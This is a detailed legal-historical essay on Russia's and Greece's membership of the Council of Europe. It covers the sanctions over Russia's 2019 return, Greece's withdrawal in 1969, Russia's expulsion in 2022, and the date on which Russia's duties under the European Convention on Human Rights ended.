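In July 2017 Russia also stopped paying its contribution to the Council of Europe, which had recently been more than a tenth of the budget. It owed about €55 million for 2017 and 2018, and Glas expected the debt to reach €90 million by the end of 2019. Turkey cut its own contribution at about the same time, which made the shortage worse.

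Under Article 9 of the Statute, the Committee of Ministers may suspend a member's representation in both the Committee and the Assembly until the member pays what it owes. The Committee could normally do this after six months, but it relied on a 1994 decision that let it wait two years in "exceptional circumstances". The Assembly urged the Committee in March 2018 to apply Article 9, but it did not. In October 2018, Thorbjørn Jagland, then Secretary General, warned that Russia could lose its representation in June 2019.

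The Assembly was due to elect Jagland's successor that month. Russia threatened to leave the Council of Europe if its delegation could not vote, so both sides had a deadline.

### The return of 2019

Russia wanted the Assembly to give up its power to challenge credentials and impose sanctions. A proposal to limit that power had failed in the Assembly in October 2018. France and Germany then worked on a compromise among the governments. On 17 May 2019, the foreign ministers met in Helsinki and declared that every member had an equal right to take part in both political bodies unless the Committee had applied the Statute's own sanctions. They added that they would welcome all delegations in June. Glas notes that the Statute lets the Assembly make its own rules and gives the ministers no authority over them. The governments, which had twice declined to use Article 8, were now pressing the parliamentarians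 to give up their substitute for it.

On 24 June the Assembly gave way. By 118 votes to 62, with 10 abstentions, it allowed Russia to present credentials mid-year and changed its rules so that a challenge to credentials could no longer remove any delegation's right to vote, speak or sit in its bodies. Georgian and Ukrainian members challenged the Russian credentials the next day. On 26 June the Assembly ratified them without sanctions, by 116 votes to 62 with 15 abstentions, and the Russians took part in electing the new Secretary General.

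Sir Roger Gale, the British member who reported on the challenge, acknowledged that Russia had made no real progress on the Assembly's demands. He still recommended accepting the delegation. If the Assembly rejected it, Russia might leave and its citizens would then lose access to the Court, while a delegation in Strasbourg would have to answer to the Assembly's monitors again. But he thought a return without penalties would look like a reward for four years of non-co-operation, so he proposed barring the Russians from observing elections, writing reports and holding committee offices for the rest of 2019. His committee left these penalties out of the text it sent to the Assembly.

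The Assembly instead made requests, with no penalty for refusing them. Its resolution, which has the same title as Gale's report, *Challenge, on substantive grounds, of the still unratified credentials* (2019), called on Russia to free 24 captured Ukrainian sailors, pay its debts, co-operate with the MH17 investigation and let monitors in.

Seven delegations, from the Baltic states, Georgia, Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine, protested that the organisation was losing the trust of the people it was meant to protect. Ukraine's delegation suspended its work for the session, according to Ukrinform's *PACE ratifies credentials of Russian delegation*. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group had warned beforehand that the new rules would make it easier for Russia to remove sanctions by blackmail. Glas concluded that Russia had won, and doubted that a state that paid less would have been treated the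 same way. A third of the members paid too little to cover the cost of one judge and two staff.

The Assembly got something in return. Later that year, Russia paid most of its debt for 2017 and 2018, and in September it released the sailors in a prisoner exchange with Ukraine, though an international tribunal had already ordered it to free them. When members challenged the Russian credentials again in January 2020, the Assembly cited progress and ratified them by 96 votes to 44 with 7 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly ratifies credentials of Russian delegation* (2020) reported. The Assembly imposed no sanctions in 2021 either, although Russia had just jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

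### Russian rules for blocking judgments

During the dispute over seats and money, Russia also loosened its ties to the Court. A 2015 law gave Russia's Constitutional Court the task of deciding whether the country could carry out a Strasbourg judgment, and required it to forbid compliance if it found that the judgment conflicted with the Russian constitution.

The Constitutional Court used the law in only two cases. The first, in 2016, concerned prisoners' right to vote. The second concerned Yukos, an oil company that the state had dismantled after arresting its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky. The Strasbourg Court had awarded €1.8 billion in 2014, the largest sum in its history. In January 2017 the Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution barred Russia from paying. Kahn suspects that Russia passed the law with Yukos in mind, and says the ruling was the first time a member state's highest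 court had flatly refused to let a Strasbourg judgment take effect.

In July 2020, a year after its delegation returned, Russia amended its constitution. Article 79 now bars the enforcement of decisions by international bodies that are based on treaty interpretations conflicting with the constitution. Under Article 125, the Constitutional Court rules on whether a decision can be enforced. The amendments did not change Russia's duties under the Convention, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty, but they gave officials a legal ground at home for refusing to comply.

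Russia left many judgments unexecuted, mostly without using this procedure. The Committee of Ministers asked the Court to rule on Azerbaijan's non-compliance in 2017, but never on Russia's.

### Why the sanctions failed

The sanctions were weak, mainly because the governments chose not to use stronger ones. Losing voting rights in the Assembly inconvenienced a few parliamentarians, while the Russian government kept voting in the Committee of Ministers. Russia could retaliate much more strongly, by withholding its contribution and threatening to remove its whole population from the Court's jurisdiction. Brummer accepts that the organisation had few sanctions available but puts more blame on its members' unwillingness to use them.

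Bates, Dzehtsiarou and Forde (2025), in *Russia, the Council of Europe and the European Convention on Human Rights*, examine the whole of Russia's membership. In a summary of the book on the international-law blog EJIL:Talk!, they blame Russia's bad faith first, then the Committee's failure to hold Russia to account, and finally the wider system, including the Court and the monitoring bodies. They describe the events of 2019 as blackmail by Russia and appeasement by the Council of Europe.

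Russia did not change course in Chechnya during 2000 or in Ukraine during 2014 and 2015, while the sanctions were in force, so the later reversals cannot explain why the sanctions failed. The reversals did harm afterwards, because other governments could see that withholding money had worked, and because the Assembly had given up its main penalty for every member.

The Council of Europe probably had no sanction that would have returned Crimea to Ukraine. The European Union and the United States imposed economic sanctions that hurt Russia far more than losing its votes in Strasbourg, and it kept the peninsula. But Russia valued its place in the organisation. It passed laws to join and paid most of its arrears once its delegation was back. The Assembly might have obtained smaller concessions, such as access for its monitors, if it had made them a condition of the delegation's return in 2019.

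Suspending Russia under Article 8 in 2014 would have put pressure on the government itself. It might also have driven Russia out, as the prospect of a vote had driven out Greece, and Russians would then have lost access to the Court about eight years earlier. The ministers had good reason to fear this, but they could not credibly threaten to remove Russia as long as they feared its departure more than Russia did.

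## Choosing between withdrawal and expulsion

In December 1969 and March 2022, the Committee of Ministers had the votes to act against a member state, but the member announced that it was leaving before the Committee had finished. The Committee let Greece withdraw and dropped its own sanction, whereas in 2022 it noted Russia's letter and expelled Russia the next day. The wording of Articles 7 and 8 of the Statute had not changed between the two cases, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Committee followed it in 2022.

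### Paris, 12 December 1969

Early in the Paris meeting, several governments circulated a draft resolution to suspend Greece. Nine sponsored it at first and two more joined them, according to George Thomson, the minister who spoke for Britain in Paris (Hansard, 1969). The eleven were Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and West Germany.

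The sponsors were one short of the 12 votes they would need if every member voted. But Switzerland had indicated that it would vote against Greece, and because the threshold was two-thirds of the votes cast, any abstentions would reduce the number needed. Apart from Greece, only Turkey, Cyprus and France still opposed action. They moved to postpone the decision and lost. If those four had voted against suspension while Austria and Malta abstained, the resolution would have passed by 12 votes to four. In May, a British member of parliament had asked whether the decision had to be unanimous. According to Hansard, the Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, replied that such a rule would not make sense, presumably because Greece could then have vetoed its own suspension.

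Pipinelis, the Greek foreign minister, gave a long speech about the causes of the coup, possible reforms and the Commission's recommendations, but did not give a date for elections. Thomson said that Britain and most other delegations thought Pipinelis's programme fell "well short" of what the Statute required, and several ministers spoke in favour of suspension. Aldo Moro, the Italian foreign minister, who was chairing, then suggested a break for lunch. Pipinelis demanded the floor, announced that Greece was withdrawing under Article 7 and walked out.

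A few weeks earlier, after newspapers published the leaked report on torture, the British ambassador in Athens had advised Pipinelis to withdraw voluntarily if the junta would not agree to a timetable for restoring democracy. Pipinelis had wanted to stay because he expected an exit to increase the pressure on the junta. He later told the American Secretary of State, William Rogers, that he regretted the withdrawal.

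The ministers now needed a different text, and in the Council of Europe's *Resolution (69) 51 on Greece* (1969) they stated that Greece had "seriously violated Article 3", noted its withdrawal and concluded that there was "no need to pursue the procedure for suspension". Thomson reported that they adopted the resolution unanimously, with the foreign minister of Cyprus not taking part. France and Turkey, which had tried to delay a decision earlier that day, therefore supported a formal finding of serious breach. Pipinelis had avoided the sanction but not the finding, and had made agreement easier for the other governments, which no longer had to decide whether to punish an ally.

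### The sanction that Greece avoided

The draft before the ministers was for suspension, although many later accounts say that they were about to expel Greece. Thomson described the draft as a suspension, and the ministers used the same word in their final resolution. When Greece rejoined, Reuters (1974) reported that it had quit when faced with suspension.

Withdrawal and expulsion were already being confused in 1969. *Council of Europe* (1969), a May report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said Greece faced "expulsion". The American Society of International Law reprinted the Parliamentary Assembly's January recommendation under the heading *Council of Europe Action on Possible Expulsion of Greece* (1969). The Assembly had not used the word "expulsion" in that recommendation, but had recalled an earlier plan to consider suspension. It had told Greece to consider withdrawing. The ministers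 put this more strongly in December, when they wrote that the Assembly had "required" Greece to withdraw.

The eleven sponsors had proposed suspending Greece, which would have left it a member, bound by the Convention and able to recover its seats without applying to join again. Suspension is easily confused with expulsion because Article 8 puts suspension and the request to withdraw in the same sentence, and a suspension could have been the first step towards expulsion. By withdrawing, the junta brought on itself a heavier consequence than the sponsors had proposed. But it could present the exit to Greeks as its own decision, and its leader, Georgios Papadopoulos, warned the country's Western friends to keep their hands off Greece.

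### A member in name only

Greece gave notice so late in the year that, under Article 7, it remained a member until 31 December 1970, 384 days after Pipinelis walked out. If it had given notice before October, its membership would have ended at the end of 1969.

The other ministers did not want to sit with a Greek representative for another year, but the Statute gave them no way to shorten the notice period, and they had just dropped the draft that would have suspended Greece. They therefore recorded their understanding that Greece would "abstain from any further participation" from that day, and made this the condition for not pursuing suspension. If a Greek delegate had attended a meeting in January, they could presumably have revived the draft.

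Both sides kept to the arrangement. Moro told the meeting that in practice Greece had ceased to be a member immediately. On 19 February 1970 the Greek government announced that it would not take part in the Committee because it no longer considered itself a member. The Assembly had already decided in January 1969 not to recognise any Greek delegate's credentials until the country had a freely elected parliament.

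Greece was absent from both political bodies for over a year while it was still legally a member. Vogiatzis (2022), in *‘No Longer a Member State of the Organisation’*, follows an earlier commentator in calling this a de facto suspension. It worked because Greece did not want to attend. If a government had insisted on keeping its seat until the last day, the ministers would have had to vote.

### Twenty days in 2022

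On 24 February 2022 the Committee called on Russia to stop its military operations in Ukraine and arranged an extraordinary meeting for the next day. On 25 February, after an exchange of views with members of the Assembly, it suspended Russia under Article 8, which it had never used before. Forty-two governments voted in favour, ten more than the Statute required. Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou, a human-rights lawyer at the University of Liverpool, gave the figure in a Völkerrechtsblog interview of 26 February, *The Closing Door in Strasbourg* (2022).

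The Committee set out the effects a week later in the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1 on legal and financial consequences of the suspension* (2022). Besides its places in the two political bodies, Russia lost its seats in the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities and on many expert committees. It still had to pay its contribution. It could attend the Committee's meetings on the execution of judgments in its own cases, but only to give and receive information, without a vote.

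Dzehtsiarou thought the suspension could end with Russia withdrawing, the Committee expelling it, or Russia stopping the violation and recovering its rights. The Committee had said that "channels of communication remain open", which he took as a hint that it would reconsider if Russian troops left Ukraine. But a deputy speaker of the Duma had already ruled that out, and former president Dmitry Medvedev had called the suspension a "good opportunity" to bring back the death penalty. Dzehtsiarou thought Russia would most likely withdraw.

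On 10 March Russia announced that it would no longer take part in the organisation, but it did not give formal notice of withdrawal. The same day, the Committee asked the Assembly for its opinion on making further use of Article 8, which it had not needed to do before the suspension. The Assembly had already called an extraordinary session for 14 and 15 March.

Shortly before the Assembly voted on 15 March, Russia notified the Secretary General that it was withdrawing under Article 7 and intended to denounce the Convention. Its foreign ministry accused EU and NATO countries of turning the Council of Europe into "an anti-Russia policy tool". The Assembly's president told members that the notification would not affect their debate or vote.

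The Parliamentary Assembly then unanimously adopted Opinion 300, *Consequences of the Russian Federation's aggression against Ukraine* (2022), in which it concluded that Russia could "no longer be a member State". It advised the Committee of Ministers to request that Russia withdraw "immediately" and, if Russia did not comply, to set the earliest possible date for ending its membership. Assembly members had added "immediately" by amendment, as the draft in the Assembly committee's report had called only for a request to withdraw.

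After 10 p.m. the Secretary General, the chair of the Committee and the president of the Assembly jointly announced that they would proceed under Article 8 alone. Agence Europe's *Russian Federation officially excluded* reports that the Committee moved its 17 March meeting forward to 16 March. In the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022), the Committee noted the Russian letter and decided, "in the context of the procedure launched under Article 8", that Russia ceased to be a member on 16 March. Staff in Strasbourg took down the Russian flag and the plaque giving the date Russia had joined.

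### Whether a member can resign first

Under Article 8 the Committee may expel a member that does not comply with a request to withdraw "under Article 7". The drafters did not say what should happen if the member gives notice before the Committee makes its request.

Russia could have argued that, by giving notice, it had already done what the Committee was entitled to ask. A state that withdraws at the Committee's request leaves under Article 7, at the end of the financial year, so a state that gives notice unprompted should be no worse off. Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek professor of the law of international organisations, makes the related point in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (2022) that the basic aim of Article 8 is for the suspended member to leave, which Russia's own notice would have achieved on 31 December 2022.

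The governments took the opposite view. According to Agence Europe, their ambassadors believed that any Russian notice of withdrawal was invalid once the Committee had launched the Article 8 procedure on 25 February. They did not put this view in the resolution, and it is hard to reconcile with the Statute. Under Article 8, the Committee asks a suspended member to withdraw under Article 7, so a member must still be able to use Article 7 after suspension.

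Vogiatzis, who defended the expulsion the day after it happened, argued that Articles 7 and 8 operate separately, so his case did not depend on showing that the notice was invalid. In his view, nothing in the Statute prevents the Committee from continuing under Article 8 after a member has given notice, and a state should not be able to use Article 7 to escape the consequences of Article 8. Otherwise any government facing expulsion could choose the date of its departure and describe it as voluntary.

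On this question Vogiatzis has the stronger case. Russia was still a member on 16 March, with more than nine months of its notice left to run, and Article 8 applies to "any member" in serious breach. The Greek precedent does not count against him. In 1969 the ministers wrote that they saw no need to continue with suspension, but they did not suggest that Greece's notice had removed their power to suspend it.

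### The request that the Committee never made

The Committee's failure to request withdrawal is harder to justify. The Assembly had advised it to make the request and to expel Russia only if Russia did not comply. Agence Europe explained that the Russian letter had made the request unnecessary. But the Assembly's condition for expulsion was still not met. Either the letter counted as an answer to the request, in which case Russia had agreed to leave, or Russia had not refused anything, because the Committee had not asked.

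Vogiatzis sets out two readings of Article 8. On the narrower reading, the Committee can expel only a state that refuses to co-operate. A state that agrees to leave remains a member until the end of the financial year and stays away in the meantime, as Greece did. On the broader reading, the Committee can immediately end the membership of a state in serious breach, whether or not the state co-operates. Vogiatzis concludes that the Committee adopted the broader reading and arguably went further than the Assembly had advised. In his view, this ties expulsion more closely to the breach of Article 3 and makes clear that the organisation sets the terms.

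That accurately describes what the Committee did, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of the text. The Committee may expel a member "if such member does not comply with this request", and the broader reading gives those words no function. Dzehtsiarou had interpreted the article differently in his interview, where he thought that its drafters had given priority to the "face-saving option" of inviting the state to withdraw, with forcible expulsion as the fallback.

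He did not object to removing Russia, and Vogiatzis quotes him as saying that the end of its membership "should be imminent". Helfer and Dzehtsiarou (2022) distinguished the outcome from its legal basis in *Russia and the European Human Rights System*, subtitled "Doing the Right Thing … but for the Right Legal Reason?"

Magliveras objects to the wording of two earlier texts, the Committee's decision of 25 February and its resolution of 2 March, because neither requested Russia's withdrawal. He reads Article 8 as requiring the Committee to suspend a member and request its withdrawal together. This objection is weaker, since the Committee had to consult the Assembly before making a request and did not formally seek its opinion until 10 March. Magliveras himself later describes the request as something the Committee may add after a suspension to increase the pressure.

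The Committee could probably have met the objection about the missing request by keeping to its original timetable. It had the Assembly's opinion on the evening of 15 March, so it could have sent Russia a request that night and expelled it on 17 March. However, a formal request might have helped Russia, which could have cited its letter as evidence that it had complied. The Assembly wanted Russia to withdraw immediately, but Article 7 does not allow immediate withdrawal.

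### No hearing and no appeal

Magliveras's other objections concern fairness. Under the Committee's rules of procedure, the accused member receives notice of its suspension but has no right to answer the allegations beforehand. He considers the right of reply a general principle that protects members of international organisations, especially those accused of violating fundamental principles. Russia had no opportunity to defend itself on 16 March. Magliveras dismisses as legalistic the argument that it could not attend because it had already lost its seat.

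His complaint is stronger against the expulsion than against the suspension, since Russia still held its seat when the Committee met on 25 February. Greece spoke for itself twice. In May 1969 its representative told the ministers what the junta had done and planned to do, and they gave Greece until December. Pipinelis then spoke at length in Paris.

A hearing would hardly have changed the outcome in 2022, because Russia did not deny that its army was in Ukraine. But the Committee could easily have invited a written reply. The omission would matter more if the Committee wanted to expel a state over something the state denied, such as secret torture, because the rules would let it do so without hearing the state's answer to the evidence.

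The Statute also has no procedure for settling disputes over Article 8, and a suspended or expelled member cannot appeal to a court. The Committee therefore judged the extent of its own powers. No court examined whether it could disregard Russia's notice of withdrawal or skip the step of requesting that Russia withdraw.

Magliveras also considers whether the Committee had lost the power to expel members by not using it for more than 70 years. He suggests that states might have come to expect that the Committee would never use it, but he accepts that the Committee had not given it up. He proposes amending the Statute, or at least the Committee's rules, to provide for a right of reply and to settle whether the Committee can expel a member that has already given notice of withdrawal.

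Magliveras notes that most other organisations, including the European Union, cannot expel a member at all. The United Nations can expel a member without suspending it first, and its Charter does not require that the member has refused to resign. A similar clause in the Council of Europe's Statute would have avoided the argument over the missing request to withdraw, but not the argument over a hearing.

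### What the label changed

In law, withdrawal is the state's own act, whereas expulsion ends its membership without its consent. Cowell points out that expulsion fits poorly with treaty law, which relies heavily on consent, and that the governments decided both cases out of expediency, with little thought for the effect on duties under the Convention. Vogiatzis was inclined to think that an immediate expulsion also ended those duties immediately. Within a week, the Court decided that they would last until 16 September, as the ECHR Blog's *ECHR Continues to Apply for Russia Until 16 September 2022* (2022) reported.

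The Committee recorded a serious violation of Article 3 in both resolutions, so a state that withdraws can still be formally condemned. A former member rejoins by the ordinary route, an invitation from the Committee under Article 4 of the Statute, whether it withdrew or was expelled.

Expulsion brought the end of Russia's membership forward by 290 days, from 31 December to 16 March. The practical effect was modest, because Russia had already lost its votes when it was suspended. But Article 7 has no rule on whether a state may take back its notice, and expulsion removed any chance that Russia would try. Expulsion also cost the Council money. As a suspended member, Russia would have owed its contribution for all of 2022. After the expulsion it owed only the share up to 16 March, plus its arrears, according to FLAC, an Irish legal-rights organisation.

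The label mattered most for how each side could describe Russia's departure. Expulsion under Article 8 meant, as Magliveras puts it, that the organisation was punishing a member for blatantly violating its obligations, while withdrawal under Article 7 would have let Russia present itself as protecting its vital national interests. The Council of Europe's leaders clearly cared about this, since they issued their joint statement within hours of the Russian letter. The Parliamentary Assembly later welcomed the decision "to exclude" Russia, and Cowell observes that it suited the organisation politically to maintain that it had expelled Russia. After the concessions of 2019, the governments also had reason not to let Russia dictate the terms again.

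The Greek case suggests that a state gains less than it might hope by withdrawing before it can be expelled. The junta withdrew to save face, but it left with a unanimous finding against it, and many writers still describe its departure as an expulsion.

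## Fixing the date on which human-rights duties end

The Committee of Ministers ended Russia's membership on the day it voted, but a departing state's human-rights duties end on a separate date because the Convention has its own exit clause. The date the Convention stops binding the state is the one that matters to victims.

The six months' notice clearly applies to a state that denounces the Convention, but it is less clear whether it applies to one that only loses its membership. Under the clause's third paragraph, such a state ceases to be a party "under the same conditions", and the drafters did not explain whether the notice period is one of them. The Commission came close to settling this in 1970 but did not, so the Court had no ruling to follow when the question arose for Russia.

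### Two Greek notices

On 12 December 1969 the Greek government sent the Secretary General two notes, one denouncing the Convention and the other withdrawing from the Council of Europe. The Council's secretariat replied five days later that the six months' notice would end on 12 June 1970, so the denunciation would take effect on 13 June. The withdrawal took effect only on 31 December 1970.

After June, Greece was still bound by the European Convention on Establishment, a 1955 treaty on the rights of members' citizens living in one another's countries, until its membership ended in December. The Council of Europe (1974) recorded this in a draft letter prepared for Greece's return.

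The Committee of Ministers ruled in the first Greek case on 15 April 1970, two months before Greece's notice period ended. Cowell records that the junta, when invited to join the discussion, replied that it had "no intention whatsoever" of doing so. Denmark, Norway and Sweden had already brought a second case by the time of the ruling.

### The trial of the 34

On 27 March 1970 an extraordinary court martial in Athens began trying 34 alleged members of Democratic Defence, an illegal opposition group. The investigation had begun in July 1969, after an explosion badly injured a professor named Karageorgas at his home. According to the indictment, he had been setting a time bomb. Four army majors sat with the presiding judge, a civilian who held the rank of lieutenant-colonel for the trial.

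On the first day, defence lawyers read statements by three defendants who said they had been tortured. On 8 April the prosecutor asked for the death penalty for Karageorgas. The three Nordic governments applied to the Commission two days later, and on 11 April its acting president asked Greece to suspend any executions while the case was pending.

The court martial gave judgment the next day. It sentenced Karageorgas to life imprisonment, three others to 18 years and 23 more to between one and 15 years, though it suspended seven of those sentences. It acquitted the remaining seven defendants. Nobody received a death sentence, but it is unclear whether the request from Strasbourg influenced the outcome.

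The Nordic governments alleged torture and an unfair trial. The European Commission of Human Rights' *Decision of the Commission as to the Admissibility of Application No. 4448/70* (1970) summarises their evidence, which included detailed statements by nine defendants who described severe beatings, *falanga* and days without food or water. One said that threats concerning his wife had forced him to declare in public that he was well treated. The governments also said that the president of the court martial had threatened a defence lawyer with prosecution for raising the subject of torture.

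### Whether Greece was still bound

The junta replied that Greece had left the Council of Europe on 12 December 1969 and had therefore stopped being a party to the Convention the same day. The junta also claimed that the secretariat had agreed to apply the Convention in future only to the first Greek case.

The European Commission of Human Rights rejected both arguments in its *Partial Decision of the Commission as to the Admissibility* of 26 May 1970. The secretariat had written that the denunciation would not affect earlier duties and had mentioned the first case "in particular", which did not exclude other cases. The denunciation would take effect only on 13 June. Greece was also still a member, because its notice under Article 7 ran until the end of the year.

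Even after 13 June, Greece would remain answerable for earlier acts. The alleged torture and the trial had taken place between July 1969 and 12 April 1970, so the Commission was competent to hear the case and would remain so.

The Nordic governments had gone further and argued that a state withdrawing from the Council of Europe also remains bound by the Convention for six months. The Commission did not need to decide this because Greece had denounced the Convention separately and was still a member, so its duties continued whether or not this argument was correct.

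### Jurisdiction without evidence

The Commission gave Greece four weeks to answer the claim that the defendants did not have to go through the Greek courts first, but Greece did not reply. On 16 July, a month after the cut-off date, the Commission declared the case admissible. It reasoned that the requirement to try domestic remedies did not apply to either kind of complaint, because the torture allegations, if true, would be further proof of the practice it had found in the first case, and the court martial rested on special legislation.

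The case went no further because the junta now refused to co-operate at all, and the Commission could not establish the facts without it. In 1969 the investigators had at least questioned witnesses in Athens and inspected the security police headquarters. The junta had since pardoned one defendant, Starakis, and expelled him from Greece, and the Nordic governments had offered him as a witness. But the officers accused of torture and most of their alleged victims were still in the country. On 5 October 1970 the Commission sent the Committee of Ministers a report on "the present state of proceedings", and the case then lay dormant for years.

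After the junta fell in 1974, the new Greek government wanted the case closed, and the Secretary General agreed. His staff drafted a letter telling the Commission that the Committee considered the case obsolete, though only the Commission could end it. The Nordic governments said they did not wish to proceed, and the Commission closed the case on 4 October 1976 without ever ruling on whether the defendants had been tortured.

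### March, September or December

When the Committee expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, the Court's president suspended work on all applications against it until the judges had considered the consequences. Jörg Polakiewicz, the Council of Europe's director of legal advice, had told his staff to review the Greek documents, but according to Cowell they struggled to find clear principles in them. Greece had denounced the Convention, while Russia had only written that it intended to.

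On one reading of the exit clause, Russia's duties had already ended. The third paragraph of what is now Article 58 provides that a state that ceases to be a member "shall cease to be a Party", which suggests that both happen on the same day. Sebastián Mantilla Blanco sets out the case for linking the two dates in *A Backdoor Exit from the European Convention on Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The equally authoritative French text has the singular "sous la même réserve" where the English has "under the same conditions". The French phrase may refer only to the rule that a state stays responsible for its earlier acts, and not to the notice period.

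He also points out that if the notice period applies to expelled states, so should the rule that a state can denounce the Convention only after five years as a party. A state expelled in its second year could then remain bound for years without being a member, although the Convention is open only to members.

Mantilla Blanco considered the expulsion invalid because Russia had already given notice of withdrawal. In his view, Russia's membership and Convention duties should therefore both have lasted until 31 December 2022, rather than ending in March. An expulsion that followed the Statute, however, would have let the Committee end both at once.

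The full Court met on 21 and 22 March and chose a date between these two. In its resolution, the European Court of Human Rights (2022) declared that Russia would cease to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, and that the Court could judge acts and omissions that occurred until then. It referred to the Convention's purpose of giving people "practical and effective protection", but did not explain how it had interpreted the third paragraph. It also lifted the suspension of Russian cases and left open any legal questions they might raise.

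The Committee of Ministers adopted the same date on 23 March, after several days of intense consultations with the Court, according to Agence Europe's *Russia will only cease to be under jurisdiction of European Court* (2022). The Committee's decision, the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3 on legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022), treated the Convention as an exception, since Russia's duties under the Statute and most other treaties open only to members had ended on 16 March. Russia remained bound by treaties that non-members can join.

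The Court should have given its reasons, but September is easier to defend than March as the end date. If expulsion ended a state's duties immediately, a state expelled for serious violations would be free of the Convention six months sooner than one that denounced it. Mantilla Blanco calls the Court's approach "fairly novel", though the Nordic governments had made much the same argument in 1970.

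However one interprets the third paragraph, the Convention ceased to bind Russia on 16 September if Russia's letter of 15 March counts as a denunciation and the six months run as they did for Greece.

The Duma passed legislation ending the Court's jurisdiction in June 2022, three months ahead of this timetable. But a 2013 decree allowing Russian courts to apply the Convention remained in place until Russia's Supreme Court declared it void, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Supreme Court Voids European Convention on Human Rights* (2026).

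### Whether expulsion should release a violator

Mantilla Blanco's larger objection is to the exit clause itself, which frees a state from its human-rights duties after the Committee expels it for violating human rights. He calls this "bizarre". Under the general law of treaties, one party's serious breach can justify the others in ending an ordinary treaty, but not in ending the protections in a humanitarian one, because these exist to benefit people and not as an exchange between governments.

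He would delete the third paragraph, so that an expelled state remained bound until it denounced the Convention itself. The American Convention on Human Rights already works this way. Only members of the Organization of American States can join it, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2020 that leaving the organization does not end a state's duties under the American Convention.

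The best argument against deleting the paragraph is that this would rarely keep a determined government bound for much longer, because such a government could denounce the Convention itself, as Russia had announced it would. Cowell cites the jurist Egon Schwelb, who wrote that the humanitarian exception was meant to prevent a treaty from ending immediately, not to stop states from using its withdrawal clause. The six months partly meet that concern.

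Cowell still has reservations about expulsion, because the people who lose the right to complain are not the ones who broke the rules. Even a judgment that the state ignores gives victims a hearing and an official finding. Mantilla Blanco's reform would help most if an expelled government were unwilling or hesitant to denounce the Convention. The government would have to decide to leave and defend that decision at home, whereas under the present clause expulsion also removes the state from the Convention.

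Cowell also sees a weakness in the rule that preserves responsibility for earlier acts. The rule refers to "such a denunciation", which is a voluntary act, so an expelled state that had never given notice could argue that the rule did not cover it. Cowell thinks a court could answer this argument by relying on the special nature of human-rights treaties, as the Inter-American Court did in 1999 when Peru tried to withdraw from its jurisdiction during a case.

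### Four events on either side of the cut-off date

Suppose officials beat a person on 10 April, 10 August and 10 October 2022, and detained the person from 1 September to 30 November. The table shows how the Court's resolution applies to a Russian in Moscow and a Ukrainian in a Russian-occupied town. The last column covers a Ukrainian who suffered the same treatment from Ukrainian officials.

| Event | Russian against Russia | Ukrainian against Russia | Ukrainian against Ukraine |
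| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beating, 10 April 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beating, 10 August 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beating, 10 October 2022 | No | No | Yes |
| Detention, 1 September to 30 November 2022 | Only the part before the cut-off date | Only the part before the cut-off date | The whole period |

"Yes" means only that the date does not bar the application. The applicant must still meet the Court's other requirements, and the Ukrainian applicant must show that Russia was responsible for what happened in the occupied town.

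Whether the Convention protects a person depends on which state they accuse, not on their nationality. Ukraine is still a party, so anyone who claims to be a victim of its authorities, including a Russian, can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court noted this in *Russia v. Ukraine* (2023), when it struck out a case that Russia had brought in 2021 and then stopped pursuing. By contrast, Ukrainians under occupation lost the Convention's protection against Russian officials on the same day as people in Moscow.

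A complaint about earlier events can still be considered after the duties end. Someone beaten in August 2022 could apply after 16 September if they met the usual time limit, just as the Commission could accept the second Greek case in July 1970.

The Court could examine the arrest and roughly the first two weeks of detention. Under the wording of its resolution, it could not rule on the following ten or eleven weeks, even if the person stayed in the same cell under the same order. Laws and policies that remain in force create a similar problem. In January 2023 the Court applied the rule about earlier acts and found against Russia for failing to give same-sex couples any legal recognition. Cowell notes that discrimination continued after the judgment, and considers a state's duties in such cases harder to define than its duty to compensate people for past harm.

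Whether the Court could judge these complaints against Russia depended on when Russia's duties ended. An end date of 16 March would have excluded all four events, while 31 December, the date Mantilla Blanco argued for, would have covered them all, including the whole detention.

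## Deciding and enforcing the cases left behind

The Court could still judge what Russia had done before 16 September 2022, but the Russian government had stopped responding to it. In its last official communication, on 28 March 2022, Russia refused to comply with any judgment issued after 16 March, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. In 1970 the junta's silence had halted the second Greek case. The Court continued without Russia for almost four years after the cut-off date and decided about 14,500 applications by judgment. In 2026 it dropped the remaining applications, except those arising from the conflicts in Ukraine and Georgia.

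### Hearing only one side

The judges first had to establish that they could still decide Russian cases, because they had not explained their resolution of March 2022. They did this in *Fedotova and Others v. Russia*, a Grand Chamber judgment of 17 January 2023 about three same-sex couples whose relationships Russia refused to legally recognise. The Grand Chamber concluded that a departing state stays responsible for its earlier acts, so the Court could still judge those acts after the state had left. The case went ahead because the couples' complaints concerned events before the cut-off date.

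The Court also had to replace the Russian judge. In every Chamber and Grand Chamber case, the judge elected for the accused state normally sits. Russia's last judge, Mikhail Lobov, took office in January 2022, and his post ceased to exist on 16 September, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Russia* (2026), a statistical profile. The Court now gives the place to a judge elected for another country. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), for example, seven judges elected for other countries decided a complaint that four Dutch citizens and an Israeli had lodged 15 years earlier. The Court lost some expertise along with Russia's pleadings, because a national judge, though not there to defend the government, usually knows its laws better than the other judges do.

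The Court's rules already covered governments that refuse to take part. Under Rule 44C, a refusal is not in itself a reason to stop a case, and the judges may draw whatever inferences from it they consider appropriate. But they must still satisfy themselves that the available evidence supports the complaint and that the facts amount to a violation.

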